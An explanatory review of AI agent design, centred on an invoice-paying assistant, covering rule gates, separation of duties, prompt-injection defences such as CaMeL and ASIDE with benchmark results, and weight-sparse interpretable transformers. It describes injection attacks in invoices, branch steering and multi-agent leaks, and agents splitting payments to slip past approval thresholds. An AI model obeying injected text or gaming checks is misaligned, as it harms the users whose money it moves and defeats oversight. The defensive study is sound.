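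The comparison favours the workflows because people had spent about six weeks building and tuning them, while the loop ran on a default prompt. Tuning matters a good deal, since a better prompt raised the score of a single model call without tools from 0.47 to 0.56, level with the loop. Kumar and colleagues reply that tuning a loop is slow and expensive, which is itself a reason to prefer workflows. The test cases also came from the same benchmarks as the development cases, so the results show that workflows do well on the kinds of case their designers had in mind, but not how they handle unexpected ones like the credit note.

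A model can also write the workflow. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft a program and revise it after seeing where it failed. The best variant, which also used model-written pseudo-tools, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built workflows. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of five rounds using the same data they report. Three of the tasks needed no language model, and the generated programs did not use the tools the designers had provided; some were hundreds of steps long. Most of these programs also worked on new cases. But people often choose a fixed workflow because they can read it, and programs like these lose much of that advantage.

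### Checking each action against written rules

A programmer can leave the loop free and still check every action before it takes effect. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such checks. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and a response. Their example concerns a bank transfer that needs the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a family member. For the invoice assistant, a similar rule would be:

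```
rule @unknown_account
trigger pay
check !is_known_account
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the model proposes a payment, the program looks up the account number. If the number isn't on the supplier list, the program asks the user before making the payment. It could instead stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or tell the model which rule it would have broken and let it try again. The check takes a few milliseconds, while the runs in the study lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

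The rules had the largest effect on an agent that carried out household tasks with a robot arm. Without them, it completed between 0% and 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it completed none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of these same hazards, however, so the rules might well have failed to stop a new one.

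Rules written by a model had more gaps. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of risky programs it had not seen, but some of the rules covered only the files named in its examples. In the household tasks, o1 responded to a vague request to prevent unsafe pouring by banning all pouring, which would also stop the agent from watering a plant.

Even a correct rule can catch only the errors it checks for. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) puts a rule-based gate in front of agents that handle airline bookings. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that doesn't qualify for cancellation under any part of the policy, and the agent cancels it. The gate can block this because the database shows whether a booking qualifies. Applied to recorded runs, the gate would have intervened in 24 of 100 runs with Qwen3-235B, and all 24 of those runs had failed. With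 the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, it would have intervened in only 7 of 200. Most of that model's wrongful actions were permitted calls with the wrong flight, payment or passenger details, which a rule about eligibility can't detect.

Likewise, a rule that allows payments to known suppliers would let the assistant pay invoice 398. A stricter rule could require the newest unpaid invoice, but then the programmer has to define "newest" in code, and so makes the decision that was meant for the model.

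Rules that forbid actions also don't ensure that an agent finishes its work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, includes 165 tasks that forbid certain actions or changes. Agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of 2,640 attempts, and most of their failures on these tasks came from not completing required steps. Stricter prohibitions would improve such agents little.

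### Separating proposal from approval

Companies have long required one person to request a payment and another to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that can run commands and change files. A planner drafts actions, and a gate made of fixed rules allows each one, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent cannot modify the gate, its rules or the log.

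An approval has to be specific for this to work. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action, and the agent could still change the file before running it. Jing tied each approval to the exact contents of the file and made the approval valid only once. An approval in the invoice task would likewise need to specify the amount and the account number, and be valid only once. Otherwise the assistant could get approval to pay Harlow Paper 1,240 euros and then send the money elsewhere, or send it twice.

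An agent without these controls could complete all 54 ordinary tasks, and the complete system finished 48 of them (88.9%). The six failures came from the operating system's sandbox, which restricts where a program can write, rather than from the gate's rules. The sandbox allowed writes to fewer folders than the gate did, so the gate approved actions that then failed. Making the two layers' permissions match more closely might recover some of these tasks.

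In return, the share of attempts to get round the rules that succeeded fell from 98.3% to 30.8% with the gate and its checks, and to 7.7% with the sandbox added. Jing obtained the 7.7% figure, and an initial task completion rate of 79.6%, from a simplified model of the sandbox. That model wrongly refused five harmless read operations, and Jing later corrected the completion rate for this. A partial rerun on the real sandbox gave a similar overall rate of successful attacks, 7.6%, but different attacks succeeded. The overall rate is therefore more trustworthy than any claim about which attacks the system stops.

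A fixed gate gives the same verdict every time for the same action and rules, but a language model asked to approve actions may not. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each model about each of 150 cases five times. Although the temperature was set to 0, which should remove most of the randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

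The three models together let through 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This figure is probably higher than it would be in an office, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request.

A reviewing model also needs to differ from the model it reviews, or it may miss the same errors, as the reviewer in Huyut's bank test did. Agents can defeat separation of duties by routing approvals through one another, according to an industry analysis cited by Jing.

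### How much control should sit outside the model

Nowaczyk argues that reliability depends mainly on the architecture, and that even the best models behave inconsistently without the right structure around them. The studies above support the narrower claim that fixed code is very good at preventing failures that someone has foreseen and can express as a check. It does little to prevent wrong choices among permitted actions, and in unforeseen cases it tends to stop or do the wrong thing.

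Nowaczyk's answer to unforeseen cases comes from older research on agents. The system commits to a plan and keeps to it until a stated trigger occurs, such as a failed precondition or new evidence. The model then drafts a new plan, which has to pass the same checks as the old one. The credit note could be such a trigger. Someone still has to describe the trigger broadly enough to cover documents nobody expected, but a very broad trigger would make the agent replan all the time.

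Fixed structure also explains only the decisions that the structure makes. Rothkopf and colleagues show how a developer could use an existing algorithm to find out that the automaton kept a game from reaching the cave because the player had not yet been to a market. The algorithm cannot explain why GPT-4 wrote a scene that the automaton had not requested. Similarly, the invoice state machine's log would show that the model opened invoice 398 from the *searching* state. That narrows the investigation to one choice with a handful of options, but the log would not show why the model chose as it did.

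*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), whose title alludes to Descartes's division of mind from body, treats the boundary between model and program as the central design decision. Models learn from text that people wrote while solving problems, so they encode a great deal of knowledge about how to proceed. Connecting a model to tools so that it can act on this knowledge takes fairly little effort, and it gives people a place to log, limit and stop what the agent does.

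A drawback of this division is that everything passing between the model and the program has to fit into text or structured calls. If the model is unsure about an account number, the program can act on that doubt only if a programmer has provided a way to express it and the model uses it accurately. In animals, by contrast, prediction developed as part of the control of behaviour, and the two are densely connected. The paper uses this contrast to describe two directions in which designers could move control, but it does not conclude that agents should resemble brains.

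One direction is bounded services, which give people forecasts, plans or checks but leave any action to those people. The paper's main recent example is Scientist AI, a 2025 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It would build explanatory models of the world and report the uncertainty in them. It could serve science and act as a guardrail on agents that take actions. In the invoice task, it might estimate the probability that an account belongs to Harlow Paper and explain the estimate, and a bookkeeper would make the payment.

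Even without the `pay` tool, the system can still influence payments through its advice. People may stop checking advice that is usually right, and badly calibrated advice can do harm on a large scale. A bookkeeper who approves two hundred recommendations a day without reading them has in practice left the payment decisions to the system.

The other direction leads to integrated agents, which learn from the consequences of their own actions when to stop, what to remember and how to recover. MuZero and Dreamer, which learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions, are early examples. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* hypothesizes that such agents could adapt better to disturbances and depend less on details of the scaffold. But integrated agents are harder to build for open-ended tasks and offer fewer points at which someone outside can inspect or block a decision.

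Current agents are moving some way in that direction. Developers increasingly train models with rewards based on complete runs with tools, so the model learns which tool to try next, when to give up and how to recover from an error. Scaffold code used to make more of these decisions. An agent trained this way may look the same from outside, with the same loop and tools, and a gate can still block its payments. But this training can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the checks. For example, a rule that requires approval for payments above 1,000 euros would not stop an agent that had learned to split a payment of 1,240 euros into two.

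## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions

The invoice assistant reads files written by people outside the company. One of those files could include, below the amount due, an instruction to make a second payment to a different account. A bookkeeper would probably phone the supplier to check, but a language model might just write the second `pay` call.

Untrusted data is any text the agent reads that comes from neither its user nor its operator, and a prompt injection is text in untrusted data that a model treats as an instruction. (Some researchers also use the term for users who try to override an operator's instructions, which is a different problem.)

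### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of any file it reads as one sequence of tokens, with no separate input for instructions. Each token enters the network as a vector called its embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a token gets the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the word "pay" starts out identical in the user's request and in an invoice. The model has to work out from the surrounding text whether to treat the word as part of an instruction or as data.

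The scaffold can put markers around the invoice or add a warning not to obey it, but these are tokens too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. Other parts of computing separate data from instructions more strictly. For example, an operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable so that data stored there cannot run as a program.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that much of this research uses. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing them gave 629 test cases, each with the attacker's text placed where the agent will read it. Code, rather than a language model, inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see whether the user's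 task and the attacker's goal were achieved, because a model acting as judge might fall for the same injection as the agent.

In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. A detector that screened for injections reduced the attack success rate to 8%.

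An 8% attack success rate is still high for an assistant that can move money. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, an attacker who sent twenty emails would succeed at least once about 81% of the time.

### Two models and an interpreter

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the agent between two models. One sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees untrusted data. The other reads untrusted data but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the division alone is not enough, because an attacker who cannot change which tool the agent calls may still be able to change the data the tool receives. CaMeL therefore also tracks where every value came from.

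Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from Harlow Paper. The first model, the planner, receives this request and the descriptions of the tools. Before any tool has run, it writes a complete program (in restricted Python in the real system, simplified here):

```
emails = search_mail("Harlow Paper invoice")
latest = newest(emails)                     # compares dates
text   = read_file(latest.attachment)
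bill   = extract(text, "account, amount")   # second model
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It labels each value with its sources and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their labels. At the fourth line, the interpreter passes the file to the second model, which can return only an account number and an amount. Both inherit the label "outside file" from the file's text.

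Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a small function that checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. One function might refuse any payment to an account number that did not come from the user. Another could use the reader labels to stop the agent from emailing a payroll file to a supplier.

Now suppose the invoice contains the sentence about a second payment, to an account X:

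```
text = "Invoice 417 ... 1,240 euros ...
        [sentence asking for a payment to X]"
                               # source: outside file
bill = {account: X, amount: 1240}
                               # source: outside file
pay(X, 1240)
  rule:   account must come from the user
  source: outside file  ->  refuse
```

The agent makes no second payment, because the planner never read the sentence and its program contains only one `pay` call. The injection did mislead the second model, but could only make it return the wrong account number. The rule then caught that number because of its label.

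This rule would also block payment of a genuine invoice, since Harlow Paper's real account number comes from an outside file too. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of CaMeL's rule for AgentDojo's money-transfer tool, which roughly requires that the recipient come only from the user. They also find the rule too lax, because it doesn't require the same of the amount. If a user asks the agent to pay a friend back for flowers and the agent looks up the price online, a doctored web page could inflate the payment.

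The company could solve the first problem by having the program take the account number from its own list of suppliers:

```
pay(supplier_account("Harlow Paper"), bill.amount)
```

The amount would still come from the invoice. Protecting it too would require another rule, such as a limit or a comparison with the purchase order.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the central guarantee as control-flow integrity. In slightly simplified notation, let $u$ be the user's request, $e$ the trusted tool descriptions, and $d$ all the untrusted data. The planner writes a program $P$, and the interpreter runs it to produce a sequence of actions $a$:

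$$P = \text{Plan}(u, e), \qquad a = \text{Run}(P, d).$$

Since $P$ is written without $d$, untrusted text cannot add a tool call to the program. This holds even if an injection fully controls the second model's output, so there is no need to estimate how vulnerable that model is to injection.

But $d$ does affect how $P$ runs. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately and otherwise waits, a false due date can trigger the payment. Researchers call this branch steering. An attacker can do more when the program pays every open invoice in the mailbox, because each forged invoice adds another pass through the loop. So the guarantee is only that untrusted text cannot make the agent take an action that the program doesn't contain. The text can still influence which of the program's actions run, and how often.

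CaMeL does not guarantee that values are true. An invoice can give the wrong amount without containing any instruction. CaMeL also does not guarantee that the plan is sound. The program above would pay the latest invoice even if the company had already paid it.

CaMeL also assumes the planner can be trusted. The checker that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL gives constants in the program its highest level of trust, so a rule about where data may come from would not stop the planner from writing in an account number of its own. A model that exceeds its task without outside prompting, as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did, needs other controls.

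The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a gap that another group found in CaMeL's interpreter. If untrusted text determines which of two trusted values the program uses, the result may still be labeled "trusted", even though an attacker in effect chose it.

### Several agents, and results on AgentDojo

Companies increasingly use several agents, with a coordinator that hands parts of a task to specialists. Suppose a coordinator gets the text of the invoice from a file agent and includes it in a request for a payment agent to pay the bill. The payment agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner treats the injected sentence as part of a trusted request. The system as a whole therefore doesn't satisfy the guarantee, even though each agent does on its own.

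Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. They asked the system to send a coworker a summary of job applicants over Slack. Text planted in the database made the notification agent also email the summary to an outside address. They then proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool will violate control-flow integrity for some request.

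Their extension, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any call in which the instruction depends on a tool's output:

```
payment_agent("Pay this bill: " + text)          # refused
payment_agent("Pay the bill in the variable 'bill'.",
              variables={"bill": text})          # allowed
```

To test it, they built MultiAgentDojo, which splits AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. The table gives the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model.

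| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Attacks got past the individual CaMeL agents only by passing from one agent to another as trusted instructions. Flash Lite's low attack success rate without CaMeL is probably due to limited capability rather than resistance to attacks, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

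GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its security on this benchmark. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed texts, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt had some success against every leading model tested. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use it with the newest models than these scores are.

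CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, where teams of agents answer questions about industrial equipment, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Many failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In others, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for similar ones, and the program that called it continued anyway.

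These results also required extra documentation. An ordinary agent can read a search result before deciding how to use it, but a planner that writes `latest.attachment` before the search runs needs documentation showing that emails have a field with that name. The researchers therefore added a full description of each tool's output format, as the original evaluation of CaMeL had done. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

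They ran all these tests without rules about values, so the results don't show how much such rules protect against attacks or interfere with legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues provide some evidence about the interference. They ran CaMeL with its rules on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 tasks, failed 22 because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and blocked the other 26, more than a quarter. A stronger planner might write programs that break fewer rules, but some of the blocked tasks may need values that the rules forbid.

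### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so it can't notice that a required later step is missing. The distinction here is between safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which say that something good eventually does. "The assistant never pays an untrusted account" is a safety property, and "every dispute the assistant opens is eventually closed" is a liveness property. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, they might read

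$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{pay} \Rightarrow \text{account trusted}), \qquad \mathbf{AG}(\text{dispute opened} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\ \text{dispute closed}).$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point in every possible run", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "at some point in every possible run".

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues added to CaMeL, checks such properties before any tool runs. It turns the planner's program into a state machine, with a state for each tool call and a transition for each possible next step. A program called a model checker then searches all the paths through the machine for one that breaks a property. If it finds one, the planner receives that path as feedback and rewrites the program. The planner still receives no untrusted data, because no tool has run yet.

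For the first AgentDojo comparison, Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules about tool calls in this form. The other six depend on facts known only during a run, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those rules. Excluding tasks where both systems had a failed plan, the two agreed on whether to let the program run in 59 of 75 tasks.

The researchers then tried seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. One required the agent to isolate an infected computer eventually, and another to get approval first. For each rule, they wrote a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can catch such violations but doesn't measure how often it would help.

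Another test used plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote. In one request, a user who was short of time told the agent to skip the approval, and CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. CaMeL's labels would have allowed this bad instruction because it came from a trusted user.

A plan can obey every rule and still leave out what the user wanted, so CaMeLoT can also derive properties from the user's request. A language model picks requirements from a fixed menu, such as "this tool must be called", and code translates them into formulas. The model identified exactly the right state-changing tools for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. For the other 12, the checker could have enforced the wrong requirement.

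Even a correct liveness check shows only that every path through the program contains the required call. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so it cannot verify that the bank will accept the payment.

### Agents that remember earlier requests

When an agent stores information between requests, malicious text in that information can affect later requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday tells it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An instruction in the stored invoice can change Tuesday's plan if the planner reads it. Even if the planner does not read the invoice and the plan is fine, the account number can still be the attacker's.

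The SPA system calls the planner only once per request. The planner sees a description of each stored item, such as "details of Monday's invoice", but not its contents. During execution, the interpreter fetches the contents with their original labels.

Each label has a confidentiality level $c$ and an integrity level $i$, which measures how far the value can be trusted. With levels in a simple order, a value made from two others gets the label

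$$(c_1, i_1) \sqcup (c_2, i_2) = (\max(c_1, c_2),\ \min(i_1, i_2)).$$

A value derived from two inputs is as confidential as the more confidential input and only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore also untrusted, even if a careful model wrote it. SPA applies the same rule to conditions. If a payment goes ahead only when an untrusted invoice is overdue, SPA treats the payment as dependent on untrusted data and rejects the plan unless the payment tool accepts such data. This restricts branch steering, which CaMeL's basic guarantee permits.

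Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version that divides each task into two to five requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks stopped very few attacks, because few had succeeded without them, and they reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Most of this drop came from legitimate plans that used outside information, such as a plan to pay an invoice. Every version planned before acting, so the study has no ordinary agent for comparison and can't show how much of the security came from planning first.

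The attacks were also a weak test of memory, because only 0.6% succeeded even when the researchers let later planners read the stored contents. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to take effect on a later request, and Girrens and Wang say such attacks still need to be developed. The agents were able to reuse stored results without showing them to the planner. When an item they needed was available, they retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them.

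They suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by setting separate requirements for each argument, or by raising a value's integrity after an explicit check. In the invoice task, an account number from an outside file could become trusted once code found the same number in the supplier list.

They also tried to protect the planner from malicious tool descriptions, which it normally has to read. The planner instead described the tools it wanted, and a later step matched these descriptions to the installed tools. About three-quarters of the runs failed at the matching step, and completion fell to 14.1% even without label checks.

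### When the plan has to change

Xiang and colleagues object that an agent with a fixed plan cannot handle many real tasks. Their example is an agent that tries to fetch sales figures from a billing service and learns that the service has moved to a new address. The agent ought to look up the new address, but a fixed program would keep failing. Writing branches in advance helps little when an agent debugs software, because each repair can reveal a new fault and almost every step depends on the result of the one before.

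They argue that AgentDojo hides this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, should reveal more of it. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn's tasks as longer, with plans that change along the way and helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored every instruction in untrusted text would fail some of these tasks.

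Xiang and colleagues propose letting the planner revise its plan, with a second model approving or rejecting each change. The second model would receive only the current plan and the proposed edit, both in a structured form that contains no raw text from outside. If the assistant found the credit note for invoice 417, the planner might add a step that subtracts the credit. The edit sent to the second model would show one more file being read, a lower amount and the same recipient.

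In another proposal, the model lists every instruction it intends to follow. Code then traces each instruction to its source and either blocks those from outside or asks the user about them. A model could also write a check before it receives a web page, such as one that accepts a revenue figure only if it is a number in a particular table cell.

Xiang and colleagues make these proposals in a position paper and did not test them. They accept that security can't be completely guaranteed when a model makes security decisions, so they aim to make attacks harder to carry out.

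How much is lost depends on what the planner can learn from untrusted data. Suppose it learns only whether a document is an invoice, a credit note, a reminder or something else. If it always responds to the same category in the same way, untrusted text can lead it to at most four continuations at that point, and a person could inspect all four. This is branch steering, except that the planner writes the branches later. If the planner receives a free-text summary instead, there is no useful limit on the number of possible plans, and an injection could survive in the summary.

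### Separation inside the network

Zverev and colleagues tried to separate instructions and data within the model itself. Their method, ASIDE, changes the embeddings of data tokens. If $E_x$ is the ordinary embedding of token $x$, the network receives

$$\begin{cases} E_x & \text{if the token belongs to an instruction,} \\ R E_x & \text{if it belongs to data,} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation. It groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The rotated vector is at right angles to the original, which means that the word "pay" now looks different in a request and in an invoice from the first layer on. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the data tokens keep the same relations to one another, and the method adds nothing new to learn to the embeddings themselves.

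The scaffold selects which tokens to rotate based on where they came from, so an attacker can't turn data into an instruction by imitating the markers that separate the two. The model still has to learn what the rotation means, so the researchers trained it further on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions with inputs and answers, none of which contained an attack.

The experiments tested ASIDE on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The separation test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data, and gave a high score to models that carried it out only when it was among the instructions. Models with ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than models with the same training that used special markers and an explanatory prompt instead. General usefulness changed little.

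Attacks also succeeded less often, averaged over the models:

| Test | Markers and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of familiar kinds | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of unfamiliar kinds | 45% | 36% |

An earlier method that adds a learned vector to data tokens, instead of rotating them, did barely better than the markers. This suggests that how the tokens are distinguished matters.

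ASIDE does not guarantee that untrusted text won't trigger an action, because its rotation only marks which tokens are data. Attention heads must still copy information from those tokens for the model to read an invoice, and nothing prevents later layers from turning that information into a tool call. Whether they do depends on what the model has learned. In CaMeL, the planner never receives the invoice's text, so it cannot follow instructions in it.

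The tests also involved only single exchanges. An agent may copy a sentence from an invoice into its notes and read it again ten steps later. If the scaffold labels those notes as the agent's own instructions, the sentence is no longer rotated, much as injected text became trusted when it passed between CaMeL agents.

Zverev and colleagues consider ASIDE compatible with defences outside the model. For example, the model that extracts values for CaMeL could use ASIDE, and might then return an attacker's account number less often. CaMeL's interpreter would still have to check the number before paying.

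## Building models whose computations are easier to read

Rotating the embeddings of untrusted text makes a model less likely to follow instructions in that text, but it does not make the rest of the computation easier to read. In an ordinary transformer, few parts have a single function. The same neuron may respond to opening brackets, French surnames and the last line of a recipe.

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a network has to record whether a text mentions money, a date or a person, but has only two numbers to do it with. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

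$$\text{money} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{date} = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad \text{person} = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

This saves space and works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But the first number now changes with all three, so no one can tell from its value alone which concept is present.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures after a model is trained. The problem may be milder than it looks, since Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features those autoencoders find. Other researchers try to prevent the mixing by training models to be readable.

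### Weight-sparse transformers

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The method adds one operation to ordinary training. After each update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and shrinks over the first half of training. Each neuron ends up reading from and writing to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the vector that the layers read and update). Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training discourages it.

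The models learned only from Python code, and most had eight layers and a context of 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node here is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. A training procedure then sets the switches to minimise

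$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times (\text{number of nodes left on}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much each extra node counts against the circuit. A node that is off doesn't output zero. It outputs its average value over the training text, whatever the current input is. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

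### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works in two steps.

The first feed-forward block contains two neurons that matter. One detects quotes and is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other encodes the type of quote, with a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer then uses both. Let $k_j$ be the detector's signal at token $j$, $v_j$ the type signal, and $q$ a positive number that is practically the same for every input. Leaving out some scaling, the head computes

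$$a_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q k_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

Since $k_j$ is large only at the opening quotation mark, nearly all the attention $a_j$ goes there, and the output is roughly the type signal at that token. The model closes the string with a double quotation mark if the output is positive and a single one if it is negative.

The circuit's four components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The components also serve other functions, but few enough that a person could hope to check them all. Working out a circuit like this took a researcher about a day of work.

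A circuit for counting brackets is messier, but it allowed a better test. To decide whether to close one list or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context and uses the average as its measure of nesting depth. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the complete model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment before the list also caused errors, as expected from the circuit.

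### Are the circuits what the model uses?

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predict Python equally well, and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. A circuit still did its task when they froze every other node at its average, but the rest of the model did badly when they froze only the circuit's nodes.

These checks are weaker than they sound. The researchers acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires, among other things, that the behaviour persist when the supposedly irrelevant nodes are set to any value they take on real text, not just their average.

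Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size. But the pruning procedure also found circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori made up a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of these right, while choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes at a similar loss.

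A second experiment shows how this could mislead an investigator. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". During pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by reading the first name, or it could take a shortcut by reading the second and picking the opposite pronoun. The complete model got 81% of sentences right even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the shortcut, and their circuits got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

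A reply to the post suggests this happens because, in a large network, a search can choose which nodes to remove so that the resulting errors cancel out and leave the right answer. Removing random or deliberately awkward sets of nodes would make this harder. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zero rather than their average, which gave smaller circuits but perhaps less faithful ones, so the results may overstate the problem in the original work. They are evidence against the pruning procedure but don't settle whether sparse training itself is a good idea. The bracket test is more convincing than the circuit sizes because it checked a prediction about the complete model on inputs not used to find the circuit.

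### The price of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers but inefficient when a few nonzero weights are scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they expect that sparse models will never match the most capable dense ones.

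For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The researchers could not scale this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also suggest that very capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

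One member of the team writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that they accept the downside of having to train a new model because the circuits come out so clean. To explain existing models, they tried building bridges, which are pairs of simple learned functions that translate a dense model's activations into those of a sparse model and back. The two models have the same number of layers, with a bridge before each attention and feed-forward block, and the sparse model learns to match the dense model's computation block by block.

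In one test, the researchers gave both four-layer models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type to "single" and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model, which steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. A similar edit meant to make the dense model write a colon worked less well. These results are preliminary, and both tasks are very simple.

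### Explaining one weight at a time

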